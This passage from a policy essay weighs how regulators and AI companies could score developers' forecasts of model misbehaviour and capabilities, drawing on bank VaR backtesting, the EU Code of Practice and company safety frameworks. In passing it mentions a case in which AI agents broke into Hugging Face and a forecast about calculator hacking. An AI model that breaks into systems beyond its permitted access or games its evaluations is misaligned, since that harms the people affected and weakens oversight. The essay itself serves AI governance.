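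The standard requires tests of individual trading desks as well as the whole bank. A desk that has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, can no longer use the bank's own model to set its capital. A separate test checks whether the profits and losses the risk model calculates match those from the bank's main pricing systems. A similar check on OpenAI's simulation might have caught the mismatch that spoiled its calculator-hacking forecast.

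The capital formula now uses expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, instead of multiplying VaR. Supervisors still test the VaR because exceptions are easy to count. The international text has been in effect since January 2023, but each country decides when to apply it. US banking agencies proposed a new package of capital rules as recently as March 2026, according to a law firm's post on Columbia Law School's blog.

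### Why the comparison with banks is limited

A bank makes about 250 forecasts a year and learns the result of each one within a day. Suppose an AI developer releases one model a year and gives a 99% upper limit for each of 20 misbehavior rates. If each rate has a 3% chance of exceeding its limit, rather than the intended 1%, the developer has a 54% chance of a year in which no rate exceeds its limit, compared with 82% for an accurate developer. Collecting 250 forecasts would take more than 12 years, by which time the company's staff, methods and models would have changed.

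Asking for 90% limits would help a regulator tell accurate developers from inaccurate ones. With 20 independent forecasts a year, an accurate developer would have five or more outcomes beyond its limits in 4% of years, while a developer whose limits failed 30% of the time would have that many in 76%. But 90% limits would give the regulator less information about the rare outcomes it worries about most.

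Even the results from the banks' 250 days are not fully independent. The Basel Committee acknowledged that one sudden market change could cause many exceptions, and exceptions did cluster during the crisis. A developer's forecasts for a single model are probably even less independent.

Measurement is also easier in banking. A bank has to know its profits and losses anyway, and its accountants calculate them by established rules. By contrast, Alder needs a grader to measure how often its model invents tax rules, and that grader may be another AI model that Alder chose. A bank's investments may change from day to day, but the bank can revalue them using years of market prices. A new AI model may do things that no earlier model did, so its developer has much less history to work from.

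A trading desk that fails its tests moves to a standard formula that sets its capital requirement without relying on the bank's forecasts. AI regulators have no agreed equivalent for a developer whose forecasts they no longer trust.

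## What could a company or a regulator do with the scores?

Proposals for using forecast scores range from a private check inside a company to a ban on releasing a model. As more depends on a score, mistakes in it do more harm and a developer gains more by gaming it.

### From a private check to a condition of release

Chan suggests a low-stakes use, in which a developer scores its own staff's predictions to learn how far to trust its tests. If Alder's evaluation team expected the model to fail a set of hacking problems but it solved most of them, the team should investigate before relying on its other results. A rough score is good enough, because a false alarm only creates some extra work. There is also little temptation to cheat, since nobody outside the company sees the result.

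A developer could also print its forecasts and the later outcomes side by side in its system cards, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 in the card for the next model. Readers can then judge the errors themselves, so the score doesn't have to support a verdict. But publishing the errors puts the company's reputation at risk, which tempts it to show only the categories it predicted well or to stop publishing after a bad year. Using the same list of categories in every card would make either omission easy to notice.

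A regulator could require more tests before release, or closer monitoring afterward, for a developer whose forecasts are poor. For this use, the score has to distinguish a poor forecaster from an unlucky one, although the regulator can drop the extra monitoring if it finds nothing. Alder has more reason to cheat here, because extra tests could delay its release by weeks. Raising the requirements in small steps, as bank supervisors do with capital surcharges, limits what Alder can gain by nudging its score past any one threshold.

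Chan's strictest option is to block release, or even further training, until the developer does well on a later prediction evaluation. Ten yes-or-no questions are too few to justify that decision. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, a developer that gets 80% of such questions right in the long run would fail about a third of the time. One that gets 60% right would have a 17% chance of passing on the first attempt, but a 52% chance of passing at least once in four attempts. Because Alder can't sell a blocked model, it would have a strong incentive to keep trying and to game the evaluation.

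*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes requiring developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their safety tests, including the assumption that their forecasts of future models are accurate enough to rely on. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if these were inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart thought developers couldn't yet justify many of the assumptions, so applying the rule strictly would have stopped much advanced AI development at once.

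*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes using forecasts to decide when a developer must pause. Several AI forecasting systems, run by a government agency or its contractor, would read each developer's code, training runs and research notes and estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. If the estimate passed a limit, the developer would have to stop until the forecast risk of resuming had fallen. One sample question is whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 without certain safeguards.

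Alder couldn't skew these forecasts, because it wouldn't be making them. But it would be tempted to hide evidence from the forecasting systems, so Abaluck proposes heavy fines, loss of authorization and criminal liability for concealment. Checking the forecasts is harder than preventing concealment. Disasters are too rare to use for scoring, so Abaluck would test the systems on more frequent events, such as release dates and benchmark results. But a good record on release dates is weak evidence of skill at forecasting pandemics. Also, when an alarming forecast leads to a pause, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

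### What the EU's code requires

The clearest duty to forecast is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to a limited number of companies with the most advanced models, and artificialintelligenceact.eu puts that number at about 5 to 15.

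These companies divide major risks, such as cyberattacks, into tiers. For each risk, they must estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimates may be "time ranges or probability distributions", and the companies must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They must also tell the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, how future models may differ from current ones in "capabilities and propensities".

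The Code doesn't require anyone to score these estimates, but the AI Office will have most of what it needs to do so. Companies must send it their unredacted framework within five business days of approving it, log every change with a date and a version number, and reassess the framework at least once a year. So they can't revise an old estimate unnoticed. If a company gave a date range, the Office could apply the interval score once the outcome was known. The main difficulty is the small number of forecasts. A company with four risk categories would have at most four such estimates at a time, so the Office would need to combine many years or many companies to separate skill from luck.

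One provision of the Code comes close to using a score. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and the Code gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example of what the margin should take into account. The Code gives no formula, but a regulator could apply the idea to misbehavior rates. Suppose Alder may release its model only if fewer than 2% of replies will cite an invented rule, and in nine out of ten past forecasts the actual rate was at most 3 times the predicted rate. Alder would then need a forecast of 0.67% or less. If the factor were 1.5, a forecast of 1.33% would be enough, so more accurate forecasts would let Alder leave a smaller safety margin.

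Alder wouldn't gain from habitual exaggeration under this rule, because if it doubled every forecast, the permitted forecast would double too. But it could still gain by forecasting too low once, after years of honest forecasts, and the penalty, a wider margin, would come only later.

### What US states and companies have promised

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires "the disclosure of risk management protocols by model builders", according to CIO Dive. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the companies' own safety frameworks as a foundation for that law and for New York's RAISE Act. A regulator can score the disclosed protocols only if they contain forecasts, which depends on what the companies commit to in their frameworks.

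Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a forecast in one of its thresholds. Anthropic will treat AI research as highly automated if, among other conditions, it comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The policy does not describe a later check on whether such an expectation was right. Anthropic promises to "openly grade our progress" toward its safety goals and has published dated updates, including one from April 2026 on starting two ambitious research projects. These grades cover the staff's work rather than their predictions about models. Anthropic also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, in which it must review earlier decisions and missed goals. Anthropic could easily add a review of earlier predictions to this report.

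Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" to flag when a model may reach a dangerous capability level before its next full assessment. If a model stays below the threshold, the company is in effect forecasting that the model won't reach the dangerous level before that assessment. Each new assessment shows whether the forecast was right, so the company could publish a count of misses and false alarms, but the framework doesn't describe one. Google DeepMind may move the threshold if a model sets off an alert while still far from the dangerous level, which is sensible, but it should still record the false alarm.

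OpenAI (2026) says that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains the foundation of its approach, and that it wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law and to summarize its EU framework for the public. In the separate document, OpenAI commits to recording the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its case for a model's safety may no longer hold. A sample framework by METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the EU's code and has a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". OpenAI's public document has no such section. The EU's code requires companies to publish only a summary, so OpenAI may have given its estimates to the AI Office privately.

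In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its upcoming Astra model. If the company had registered a forecast of when its models would reach the critical threshold, a judge could now compare that forecast with the date of the announcement. But the scoring plan would have to specify in advance whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold.

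OpenAI also decides for itself when to make such an announcement, and doing so can delay its training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and an open-ended hold on the largest planned run of that kind, though OpenAI was also responding to the incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer facing such delays has a reason to declare a threshold crossed as late as possible. If a judge were scoring its forecast, the developer could also time the declaration to match the forecast.

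### Forecasts before training

Before a company releases a model, thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could act against the company's wishes. Withdrawing a model from public use doesn't prevent theft while the company keeps a copy. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* therefore called for "better forecasting of AI capabilities prior to training", so that developers can avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle.

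Sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes that companies also tell governments how capable they expect a model to be and whether it will approach a danger threshold. They would also share the planned dates, computing power and data, so that officials could check whether the figures are consistent. For example, officials could question a company that planned to use ten times as much computing power but expected no new abilities.

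Consistent figures can still be wrong, and Belfield proposes no score for the capability forecast. The proposal's later comparison is mainly about whether the company did the testing it had promised. Belfield expects companies to object that release dates and costs are commercially sensitive, and would let them share the full details with governments only. The paperwork should be a small burden, because companies need most of this information to plan a training run anyway.

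### Would more tests be a better use of the money?

Chan raises a serious objection to the whole idea, which is that a developer unsure how far its results generalize could simply run more tests instead of forecasting. If the new results also look safe, the developer may be justified in thinking the model is safe, even if some details surprised it.

A regulator that can draw test situations at random from those the model will meet can use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on how often problems occur. If none of 60 situations shows a problem, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all situations would. A developer's record of good forecasts doesn't lower that limit as directly.

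Forecasts are worth adding to tests that a regulator would run anyway, but they are a poor reason to run fewer tests. Most of the expense is in the tests themselves. A regulator that has already paid for 20 batches needs only some staff time, and care in keeping the questions secret, to collect forecasts first. Forecasts are most useful where random sampling is impossible, for instance when a developer is about to give its model a tool that no user has tried. Suppose two developers both stay under the limit on all 20 batches, but one predicted every rate closely and the other missed half of them by a factor of ten. The regulator has more reason to believe the first developer's account of how its model will behave with the new tool.

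If developers all forecast about equally badly, as Chan worries, scores won't help a regulator decide whom to trust. That finding would still justify wider safety margins for everyone, but the regulator wouldn't need to repeat the scoring for every release. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 cover one company and one model, so they can't show how much developers differ. A regulator could run a trial with several developers and no penalties, then drop the scheme if their scores were nearly the same. It may have little time to do this because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, there may be few generations of models left before they become dangerous. That would also make it hard for anyone to build up a track record.

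Outsiders also struggle to check the outcomes. Only the developer has its users' conversations, and it usually marks them with its own grader. Under the European Commission's code, a company must give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If the grader mislabeled one reply in five, five samples would contain no mistake about a third of the time. The Office can demand more samples, and the company must give independent evaluators free access to its released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators can then repeat tests, but they don't get the conversations. An auditor could instead work inside the company, run an agreed grader on the conversations and take away only the counts. To protect trade secrets, Abaluck similarly suggests sealing the forecasting systems off from the internet and having them release only probabilities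 and confidential records for the regulator.

### Who should choose the tests, run them and keep the record?

A company that only wants a private check can run the whole process itself. If the score will affect a release, the regulator should choose the tests, after inviting suggestions from outside researchers and rival companies. Both have an interest in finding what the developer has missed.

A regulator that can't run the tests itself could hire an independent auditor. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts, and between 62% and 87% agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective, depending on the type of risk. They were judging audits in general, though. An auditor that depends on developers for its income may also be reluctant to fail them.

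Under Anthropic's rules, the outsiders who review its risk reports can't have a financial interest in the company, and they shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue. But Anthropic selects the reviewers, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also admits that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for such reviews. If a score could block a release, the regulator should appoint the auditor and pay it from a fund that all developers contribute to.

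Keeping the record is the easiest job, and a government could start now. Its registry should show each forecast next to its outcome and include forecasts that never got one. Otherwise, a developer could hide a bad forecast by canceling the test.
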